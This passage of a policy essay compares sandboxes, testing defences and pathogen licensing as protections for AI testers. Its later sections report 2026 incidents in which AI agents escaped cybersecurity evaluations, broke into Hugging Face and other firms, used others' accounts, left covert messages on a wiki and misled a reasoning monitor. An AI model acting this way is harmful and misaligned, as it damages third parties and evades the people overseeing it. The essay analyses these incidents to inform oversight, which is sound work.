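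Nabil would limit tests to one or two years, with a few months' leeway. The bill would allow one holder at most ten years, not the twelve he states, which is the lifetime of the whole programme. A shorter limit would reduce the advantage that favoured companies gain over their competitors, but it would also cut short a laboratory's attempt to repeat the same test on several generations of models.

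He expects a later administration to end any sandbox that looks like a way round the rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's record supports him. The Bureau dropped its no-action letters and sandbox in 2022, then announced in early 2025, under a new president, that it would bring them back. A safety laboratory in Cruz's sandbox would share the programme with lenders who want to avoid explaining why they refuse credit. If a later Congress repealed the programme because of those lenders, the laboratory would lose its permission too.

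None of this is close to becoming law. The bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it, according to congress.wiki (2025), and appears to have gone no further. In 2026 a related idea appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill about crypto markets. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported that 78 organisations wanted the Senate to remove the Act's "AI Innovation Labs", where companies could test AI under relaxed oversight.

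The CLARITY Act then suffered a defeat in the Senate on September 15, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50 and that the bill was still pending in October. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

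### The EU's sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act originally required each member state to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline to August 2, 2027. The change took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

Many governments were probably going to miss the deadline. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, who found that only Spain's sandbox was operating. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. Others may have opened since. Spain's sandbox began with 12 AI systems, all from the Act's "high-risk" category, which includes many tools for recruitment and credit scoring.

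Participants who keep to their plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines under the AI Act. If other authorities help to supervise the test and give guidance, they cannot impose fines under their own laws either. If a data protection authority took part in this way, for example, a laboratory could probably avoid a fine over personal data that its model came across.

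The participant remains liable for any damage to third parties. If nobody can find an effective way to reduce a serious risk, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently. Unlike OSTP under Cruz's bill, the authority would not have to allow 30 days for repairs. Faster suspension would better protect third parties whose computers were at risk, but a laboratory could lose its permission with very little warning.

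These protections do not cover criminal liability. Breaking into a computer is a crime throughout the EU, and a promise not to impose administrative fines does not bind prosecutors. The sandbox also gives a laboratory little help with the AI Act, which already largely exempts scientific research.

An outside evaluator would also struggle to enter a sandbox. The sandboxes are for a "provider or prospective provider", which means someone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. A laboratory that tests another company's model does not meet this definition. It could apply if it built its own hacking agent and planned to release it, but the supervisors would mainly help it make the agent comply with the AI Act.

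Timing is another obstacle. The sandboxes are for systems not yet on the market, a limit the European Commission repeats in its draft rules, but much independent testing starts after a model's release. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the aim is faster market access, particularly for smaller companies. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that these companies would take part for free under the draft rules, while larger ones might have to pay.

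Two related articles do not help much either. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data to develop certain systems in the public interest, for example in health care. Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems on people outside a sandbox, but it normally requires their informed consent, and the owner of a server that a model enters by accident has not given it.

The best opportunity may be an EU-wide sandbox that does not exist yet. The amended Act allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to run one. It would cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* identifies as the AI Office's responsibility. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude should both qualify. The Commission planned to open the sandbox from 2028, according to a Council of the EU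 document.

A developer could bring an unreleased agent into the AI Office's sandbox and test its hacking abilities there under supervision. The Act lets authorities involve "other actors within the AI ecosystem", which could include outside evaluators. But the developer would have to apply first, so the evaluators would depend on the company they were checking. Small companies would also have priority, and none of the leading developers is small enough to qualify for it.

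EU governments want more sandboxes in other fields too. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, they agreed on common principles, including the possibility of temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the underlying proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal is only a recommendation, so it gives no authority a new power to waive the law.

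### Utah, Texas and the United Kingdom

Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* singles out Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates agreements with individual companies that soften state rules or penalties during a trial. Two of these companies, ElizaChat and Doctronic, had products and wanted customers for them. ElizaChat, an early participant, was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Doctronic, whose trial the office announced in January 2026, has an AI system that renews some prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions.

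Few companies may want a place in a state sandbox. Nabil found that at least ten states had created sandboxes for financial technology, but several had not admitted any participants by late 2021.

Texas has gone further on paper. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, lets companies test AI systems for up to three years. During that time, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish them for breaking waived state laws. But local district attorneys bring most criminal cases in Texas. The state also cannot waive federal laws such as the CFAA, and breaking a federal law is a reason to remove a participant. Officials cannot waive the AI law's core prohibitions either, including one on AI systems built to produce CSAM.

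The same Texas law contains a better protection for testers outside its sandbox. A company that breaks the law's AI rules has a defence if it discovered the violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, so developers have less reason to fear testing their own systems. The defence covers only the state's AI law and would not help a laboratory whose model had hacked someone.

The UK government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Officials would relax particular regulations for supervised trials, with health care, transport, professional services and robotics among the first candidates. The government wanted useful products to reach people sooner, and it ruled out weakening safety rules or fundamental rights. It did not offer to suspend the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes hacking a crime.

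The table shows what each scheme would do for a laboratory that wanted to test a hacking agent.

| Scheme | Who it is mainly for | What it can relax | What the laboratory would still risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Businesses with an AI product, service or production method | Federal rules and guidance | Prosecution under the CFAA or state law, and lawsuits |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Developers of AI systems not yet on the market | Fines under the AI Act, and under other laws whose authorities take part | Prosecution under national hacking laws, and liability for damage |
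| Utah | Companies with an AI product to try out | Some state rules and penalties | Prosecution under the CFAA, and lawsuits |
| Texas | Companies testing an AI system | State laws that officials agree to waive | Prosecution under the CFAA, and removal for breaking federal law |
| AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Companies whose products meet regulatory barriers | Selected UK regulations | Prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act |

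### A sandbox for testers

Singapore's sandbox is probably the best counterexample to the view that sandboxes exist only to help products reach a market. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist firms that tested their systems, and later that year it turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox. The scheme centers on testing, although the systems tested are mostly ordinary business applications. Participants get technical help and a chance to shape testing standards, but no exemption from criminal law.

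A similar scheme for frontier models could address the account closures and access refusals that no-action letters do not. If a regulator supervised the developer and the evaluator together, it could agree on access terms with them before the test and hear complaints if the developer cut the evaluator off. The American bill and the EU's Act would allow something like this, but neither requires a developer to let an outside evaluator in.

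## What does a research exemption written into law offer?

A sandbox regulator usually cannot suspend a criminal statute, but the legislature that passed it can write an exception into it. People who test image models have an especially good case for an exception, because a test that gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is probably a crime in itself, whereas a hacking test on a laboratory's own machines is legal unless the agent escapes.

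The United Kingdom legislated for this problem in 2026, but the US Congress has so far not done so. The European Union exempts research from its AI Act but not from criminal law. The United States has a much older system that allows laboratories handling dangerous pathogens to do research that would otherwise be a crime.

### Why developers cannot simply run the test

Before releasing an image model, a developer would like to know whether it can produce sexual images of children. The direct test is to ask for them in all the ways an offender might. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection charity Thorn, explains why US developers cannot do this. It compares what the law allows different groups to do with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The police can legally hold it, train software on it and generate it. Reporting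 hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, can hold it and train on it but not generate it. Developers can generally do none of these. So only the police can lawfully run the whole test, and they may lack the budget or the technical expertise.

Developers who test at all usually test whether a model can produce legal content and infer from that whether it can produce illegal content. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports Thorn's view that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can combine the two. If so, a developer might make the model safe by removing one of those kinds of picture from its training data.

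Kale and colleagues tried this idea on harmless features. They trained small image models on photographs of blonde people without glasses and of other people with glasses, but none of blonde people with glasses. The models still produced the combination in about 0.1% of pictures when the training data included 750 photographs of glasses, and in 1.5% when it included 1,000. In a second experiment, with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards the combination and got it 27% of the time with only 250 photographs of glasses.

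Removing most of the risky pictures may therefore not be enough, and a mild test could miss what a determined offender would find. The percentages would not apply to a commercial model, which is far larger and is trained on much more than portraits. In the United States, nobody outside the police can lawfully measure the percentages for commercial models.

Kale and colleagues also read the public documentation for 14 popular image and video generators. They found CSAM evaluations reported only for OpenAI's two Sora models. Other developers may be testing without publishing the results, and Mithani suggests that they don't publish because they fear the legal consequences.

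The evidence that the law deters testing is better for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than for AI testing in general. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* draws on 52 interviews and concludes that legal risk is hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team would do more of this work if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. Thorn exists to do this kind of work, so his account is hard to dismiss. Still, the report's interviewees also included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims, and nobody has counted the tests that companies decided not to run.

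A developer's promise would not protect an outside tester from prosecution either. As Longpre and colleagues recognised, a company's safe harbour can cover only civil liability.

### The UK's testing defence

The British government's solution, proposed in November 2025, was a set of clauses on testing AI models for extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and CSAM (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Parliament enacted them as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and both came into force on June 29, 2026.

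However, the sections only let the Secretary of State create a defence by regulations. As of early December 2026 there appear to be no regulations, so the minister cannot yet authorise anyone and the defence does not protect anyone.

The minister may provide defences for people he or she has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". The Act allows testing for two purposes. One is to investigate whether somebody made or adapted technology to create illegal material. A website that hosts other people's models might do this when a user uploads a suspicious file. The other is to test whether technology could be used to create such material, as a developer would want to do with a new general-purpose model.

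Activities "in connection with" a test also count, so the defence could cover keeping the images long enough to analyse them. It is less clear that it could cover using them to train a filter, because a developer would do that to fix the model, and the Act mentions only finding out what the model can do. The developer could presumably still use the prompts that got through.

The defence would apply to a specified list of offences. These include making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating sexual images of adults without their consent. The list also includes a new offence of making or possessing a "CSA image-generator", which is technology made or adapted to create abuse images. That offence will carry up to five years in prison but is not yet in force. The minister can change the list by regulations, but adding computer hacking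 would be awkward because the defence is about technology that creates illegal material, and hacking is an act rather than material.

### What the Act leaves to the minister

The Act sets no criteria for who can become an authorised tester. When the government announced the plan, it mentioned AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them taken down. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet refers only to "relevant organisations". An independent laboratory or a university could qualify under the Act's wording, but it would have no right to be authorised.

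The regulations may let the minister attach conditions to an authorisation, either standard or written for a particular tester. They may also let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to recover the government's costs. The fees could matter to a small laboratory if the scheme has only a few members to share those costs.

Breaking a condition could become a crime punishable by a fine. Losing the defence would be a more serious risk for a tester, because making an indecent image of a child carries up to ten years in prison. Whether a tester would lose the defence over a minor breach, such as a late report, depends on how the government drafts the regulations.

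Parliament votes on the rules but not on the individual decisions. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a record of House of Lords proceedings, the minister explained that the regulations would need affirmative approval, meaning a vote in favour by both Houses. The Houses normally have to accept or reject such regulations as a whole. Once they have approved the rules, the minister could authorise one laboratory and refuse another without returning to Parliament.

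Only another Act of Parliament could repeal section 111, so the principle that testing can be lawful is quite secure, but each laboratory's permission could be much less so. The Act does not require the minister to give notice or reasons before withdrawing an authorisation, and it does not limit the grounds. Section 111 does not mention appeals, although section 110, on age checks for pornography, does so twice. The regulations could still add an appeal, since the list of what they may contain is not exhaustive. Without a right of appeal, a laboratory would have to ask a court to review the decision on general principles such as fairness and legitimate expectation.

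Withdrawal would also create a problem that PredictIt did not have, because possession continues for as long as somebody keeps the material. If the minister withdrew an authorisation, images that the laboratory had made lawfully could be illegal to keep the next day. The regulations would have to give the laboratory time to delete them or hand them to the police. The tests themselves should remain protected, because the defence covered them when they took place.

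Testers whom the minister refuses have a fallback. English law already gives a defence to people who had to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the new image-generator offence has a similar one. A tester could argue that finding a model's weaknesses prevents crime. But the tester would have to prove the defence at trial, and few laboratories would want to be the first to rely on it.

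The defence will also be limited to the United Kingdom. Scotland and Northern Ireland asked to join the scheme, so one authorisation could cover all of the UK. But a British laboratory might rent computers in Virginia or test a model that runs on an American company's servers. The images would then also exist in the United States, where the defence would not apply.

### The case for a safe harbour in the United States

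Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford and a co-author of its report, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour so that companies can test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She suggests as a model the REPORT Act, a short 2024 law that requires companies to keep the material they report for longer. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent.

Mithani reports considering several weaker measures. The Justice Department could issue a public letter like its 2022 policy on security research, or the president could sign an executive order, but either could be rescinded at any time. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. A company could also negotiate privately with the department, but that would not work for a whole industry.

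Federal CSAM felonies have no time limit for prosecution, so a test conducted under this year's letter could still lead to charges in 2046. A statutory exemption would solve that problem, because the Constitution bars Congress from criminalizing an act after it has happened.

A state exemption does not protect testers from federal law. Arkansas exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but Mithani points out that testers there still face stricter federal laws.

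The most obvious objection is that an offender could pose as a safety tester. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would exclude most impostors, but also any outside researcher the company did not want to hire. The company would then decide who could examine its model, much as it does now through its terms of service.

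Kale and colleagues suggest something closer to the British scheme, in which vetted institutions could evaluate models for CSAM under secure conditions. Independent testers would do better under this proposal if someone other than a developer did the vetting. However, their approval could be withdrawn, whereas an employee covered by Pfefferkorn's statute would need no approval. Kale and colleagues accept that their version would need careful rules against misuse and leaks, and that testers could suffer trauma.

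Another objection is political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people on Capitol Hill see making red teaming safer as a favour to big technology companies, which they would rather punish. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of children, she wrote an opinion article calling for immediate hearings and a legal safe harbour, according to Newser.

Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports changing the law but questions whether xAI is much interested in making its model safer. The doubt is reasonable. A safe harbour would remove an obstacle for companies that want to test their models and an excuse for those that don't, but it would not require any company to test.

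A safe harbour for companies would also miss much of the problem. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which offenders download and retrain on their own computers. Testing before release could still help, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. But passing a test may reveal little about what the model will do after an offender retrains it.

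### What Congress is considering

No bill before Congress appears to contain the safe harbour that Pfefferkorn wants. Three bills come near the subject:

- U.S. Senate (2025), a bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, deals with CSAM in the data that developers use to train models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, would write a voluntary framework for finding and removing it. congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) notes that developers who followed the framework would get conditional immunity from civil claims. The bill has not moved since its introduction in July 2025.
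- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and then went to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).
- U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, is the only one of the three about testing models. NIST would set benchmarks for preventing abusive images and start a voluntary testing programme for vendors within 180 days.

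The storage bill shows that senators will protect people who handle CSAM for a narrow and useful purpose. But those people help the police with existing material, and protecting them is easier to defend in an election year than letting a technology company make more.

Warner's bill offers testers no legal protection. If NIST's programme went ahead under current law, vendors would presumably have to rely on proxies or police help, with all the limits that Kale and colleagues describe.

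The bill could make some testing legally riskier. It would ban offering the public a product or service marketed for getting around the controls that stop a released model from generating child pornography. The ban is plainly aimed at the trade in tools for offenders, but it has no exception for research. A firm that advertised attacks on image models' safeguards as a service to the models' developers might have to argue that the ban did not cover it. A developer could sue if someone had defeated its controls, and could choose a fixed award of $50,000 instead of proving its losses. A court could reduce the award if the firm had no reason to know it was breaking the law.

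### The EU's automatic exclusions

The EU's AI Act contains two research exclusions that need no minister's approval. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service.

A university that builds a hacking agent for experiments and never offers it to anyone should fall under Article 2(6), and a company testing an unreleased product should fall under Article 2(8). Neither has to apply, pay a fee or wait for an answer, and no official can withdraw the exclusion from one laboratory. An official could still dispute that a project fits the definition, for example if the university began licensing its agent to a security firm.

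The exclusions are of limited use to independent evaluators. When a laboratory tests a commercial chatbot, neither exclusion removes the model from the Act, because its developer made it for customers and has already released it. Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. These limits are seldom a serious problem, because an evaluator who only studies somebody else's model has few duties under the Act. Most duties fall on developers and on organisations that use high-risk systems.

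More importantly, the exclusions lift only the AI Act's own requirements. Article 2(8) requires excluded work to comply with other EU law, and national criminal law also applies. Article 2 therefore does not protect a tester whose agent breaks into a server in Lyon or whose image model produces CSAM in Munich.

German law shows how strict that criminal law can be. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines when a company might be criminally liable for abuse images that its users generate. A ban in the company's terms of use does not provide a safe harbour and may even count against the company, since it shows that the company foresaw the risk. Hosting the model outside Germany and offering it only in other countries does not guarantee protection either. The paper recommends red teaming as one way to reduce the risk of liability. A German developer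 could therefore have a legal reason to test its model, even though the results could also put it at legal risk.

### How the United States licenses work with dangerous pathogens

American microbiologists have worked under a comparable threat of prosecution for more than two decades. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the government calls *select agents*. The list includes anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. Possessing a listed agent without registering can bring up to five years in prison, though there are exemptions, such as for small quantities of some toxins.

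A laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or, for many threats to crops and livestock, with the Department of Agriculture. It must name a responsible official and submit plans for security, safety and emergencies. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries the government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Inspectors can visit before the agency grants registration and can arrive without notice afterwards.

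Registration lasts up to three years and covers particular agents, rooms and activities. The laboratory must apply for and receive written approval before changing any of these. PredictIt's operators spent years trying to infer what the CFTC's staff would accept, and a rule like this would have prevented much of the argument between them. As with a SANDBOX Act waiver, an AI laboratory would need its registration to cover a type of test rather than a named model.

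The regulations for agents that threaten human health, in Part 73 of Title 42, list the grounds on which the CDC can suspend or withdraw a registration. These include breaking the rules, belonging to a barred group and being reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The CDC can also act when necessary to protect public health and safety, a ground broad enough to cover many situations that the others do not.

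A laboratory that loses its registration has 30 days to appeal in writing. The same department decides the appeal, but its decision counts as final agency action, so the laboratory can then go to court. The withdrawal stays in force during the appeal. The laboratory must stop work at once, secure its samples and follow the agency's instructions for disposing of them.

| | UK testing defence, as enacted | US pathogen registration |
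|---|---|---|
| Who can get permission | Anyone the minister authorises | Laboratories that meet the published rules and whose staff pass FBI checks |
| How long it lasts | Left to the regulations | Up to three years, renewable |
| Inspection | Left to the regulations or to conditions | Before registration, and later without notice |
| Grounds for ending it | Left to the regulations | Listed, with a broad one for public safety |
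| Appeal | Left to the regulations | Within 30 days, then to a court |
| Illegal material after permission ends | Left to the regulations | The laboratory secures it and follows disposal instructions |

The comparison is a little unfair to the United Kingdom, because much of the American detail is also in regulations, and British ministers could still write equally good ones. But it shows that a government can license hazardous research without leaving every decision to one official's judgement.

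The CDC can still suddenly suspend work at registered laboratories. In 2007 it suspended all of Texas A&M University's work with select agents after the university failed to report an infection and several possible exposures. The university later paid $1 million to settle. In July 2019 the CDC suspended the registration of the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems decontaminating its wastewater. The institute resumed some work that November and regained its full registration in March 2020.

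Still, the Army's scientists knew which rules they had broken and what they had to fix, and they could keep their samples in secure storage until they were allowed to use them again. Their earlier experiments also remained lawful, so a later administration could not prosecute them just for possessing the pathogens while registered.

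## Does an exemption protect the public from the testing?

A laboratory that registers to work with anthrax may have to let inspectors in before it starts. AI developers faced no similar requirement when they ran hacking tests in 2026, and models from at least four of them got into other organisations' computers. An exemption would have changed the developers' legal position, but it would have kept the models out of those computers only if it had come with the right conditions.

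### What went wrong in 2026

OpenAI's July test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company turned off the filters that block such work in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The models had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On July 8, AI agents began using a previously unknown flaw in that service to get out of the test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and by July 13 they had broken into parts of its production systems.

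OpenAI had several warnings. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the package service, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They fixed the problems they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7, a day before the agents found another way out. OpenAI connected its models to the breach only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

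Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but were blocked by safety filters that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore had less freedom to use strong models than the company that ran the test.

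OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a July 28 update that its agents had also used four accounts belonging to other people on four other services during the same incident.

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. The prompts told the models they had no internet access. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The worst was the data theft that Martin recounts. The model attacked the company in four runs, and each time it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another incident, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

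Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the break-ins. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

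The UK's AI Security Institute, an official tester, also reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026) and The Indian Express's "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (September 2026).

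### How the authorities responded

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, warning that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop all internal tests of this kind until it showed that it could control them.

Formal investigations followed. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California opened an investigation in September and later served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, also served a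 subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Members of a Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI questions (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*), and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly examining several developers.

No prosecutor appears to have brought hacking charges, so a no-action letter about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would have been little use to OpenAI so far. It would not have helped with the states' letter, which relied on other laws, and a federal promise would not have bound state officials.

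### What an exemption would have changed

A bare promise not to prosecute would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI might not have applied for one either, because a company can already lawfully attack its own practice network. Conditions bind only those who apply for an exemption, and a developer that expects its test to stay inside the network has less reason to apply than an independent laboratory that fears an accident. To cover everyone, a government would have to require a licence for the riskiest tests, as the United States does for work with dangerous pathogens.

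The table gives a rough judgement of what some common conditions would have achieved if the developers had been under them.

| Condition | Anthropic's break-ins | OpenAI's July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Check before every run that the internet is closed off | Would almost certainly have prevented them | Would probably have missed the unknown flaw |
| Monitor the run live, with power to stop it | Would probably have stopped them | Would probably have stopped it, if staff had acted on the alert |
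| Report every escape, even a harmless one | Little help at first, since nobody had noticed | Could have alerted outsiders before the breach |
| Let an outside inspector examine the set-up | Could have found the open connection | Could have challenged the decision to resume on July 7 |
| Carry insurance | Could have paid the victims once Anthropic found them | Could have paid Hugging Face |

Isolation is the most obvious condition, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. It has since asked outside testers to do more than check the connection. Under *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should let the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, before the real test begins. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution. This second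 precaution matters because OpenAI's trouble started in May with a spreadsheet task that needed files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying to get them and tried to break through the package service.

When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Either kind could satisfy a condition that required only "monitoring".

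Outside checks also depend on whether employees can share information with evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. OpenAI let METR and another group, Redwood Research, review its breach, but later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three said they had been the company's contact for both groups. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. An authority can't easily judge such a dispute from outside, but its inspectors will learn less if their contacts fear dismissal.

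A promise to follow rules is a weaker condition for an exemption than a check that the developer follows them. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would treat a developer as having met certain requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had rules about isolation in July, so another promise to follow them would not have changed much.

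What triggers a report matters more than how soon it is due. The SANDBOX Act would require reports of incidents that caused certain harms, which would have covered nothing that happened at OpenAI before July 8, except perhaps by accident. A duty to report any loss of containment would have applied by June 27, or even on May 26, when an internal team first saw an agent reach the internet without permission. It's hard to know whether an agency would have acted, but it would at least have seen two warnings in a row, whereas OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how important the agents' communication was.

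Insurance would not have directly prevented any of this. It would have helped the victims of a small laboratory that could not afford to compensate them, and an insurer might inspect the laboratory's equipment before agreeing to cover it. But insurers have very few past accidents to base a price on, and the first large claim could make cover unaffordable for everyone except the developers.

### Does relief make testers careless?

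People tend to take less care when others bear the consequences of their mistakes, which economists call *moral hazard*. If an exemption protects a laboratory from penalties and lawsuits, the laboratory may spend less on containment.

Suppose a hacking test has a 10% chance of causing a break-in that costs the victim 50. Better containment costs 2 and cuts the chance to 2%, so the expected harm falls from 5 to 1. The containment is worthwhile because it prevents 4 of expected harm for a price of 2. A laboratory that has to pay for all the harm it causes will buy it. If an exemption stops the victim from suing, the laboratory saves nothing in damages by buying the containment, and a director who looked only at the budget would not buy it.

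The same example also supports the opposite argument. Suppose there is no exemption, but victims trace only a quarter of break-ins to the laboratory. Its expected bill is then 1.25 without the containment and 0.25 with it. The containment saves only 1, so the laboratory again doesn't buy it. Now suppose the government offers protection from its own penalties, leaves victims free to sue, and requires the laboratory to tell every victim what happened. If the laboratory complies, the containment again saves it 4 in damages, and it has a reason to buy.

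Liability that depends on victims detecting an intrusion was weak in 2026. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but neither of the organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed theirs, so they could not have sued anyone if Anthropic had kept quiet. This is the best argument for offering laboratories relief in exchange for disclosure. It works only if the relief is limited to government penalties, because if victims could not sue either, a laboratory would owe them nothing for the harm it disclosed.

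Developers may disclose problems even without an exemption. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, with no promise of protection. OpenAI's record is mixed. Its agents had also left messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it. The company admitted this a day after the researchers published, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

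By September 30, while several states were investigating it, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations that might have been affected by its models' misbehaviour. The threat of enforcement did not stop the company from notifying them, and may have encouraged it to be thorough. But the attorneys general used OpenAI's own announcement to describe the tests they wanted stopped, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to announce less.

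The developers had no exemption, so none of this shows how a laboratory would behave with one. They were fully exposed to lawsuits and prosecution, and OpenAI still restarted its tests two days after finding that its agents had taken over an internal service. Perhaps its staff thought they had fixed the problem, in which case changing their liability would have made little difference. A rule requiring someone outside the company to approve the restart might have made more of a difference.

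The exchange in the example would also leave a laboratory tempted to hide a break-in, since each report could lead to a lawsuit. An authority could reduce that temptation by inspecting the test logs itself. Anthropic's searches suggest that logs contain evidence of break-ins, although its first search missed a case and a small laboratory could not afford to scan hundreds of millions of transcripts.

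### When is a hacking test safety research?

An authority that offers exemptions for safety research must decide what qualifies. A developer can use a model's score on ExploitGym to judge which safeguards it needs, but also to see whether the latest training has made it better at hacking. The records of successful attacks could also be used to train the next model. The same run can serve all of these purposes, much as experiments that made bird flu more transmissible could both warn of a danger and show others how to create it.

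OpenAI's case shows how closely the two kinds of work can mix. The company ran its training and evaluations in the same research environment. The model behind most of the July breach was an internal prototype that the company had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. During part of that training, agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. When the evaluation began, the agents soon found a new way to communicate through the service. The training may have taught them some of what the evaluation then measured.

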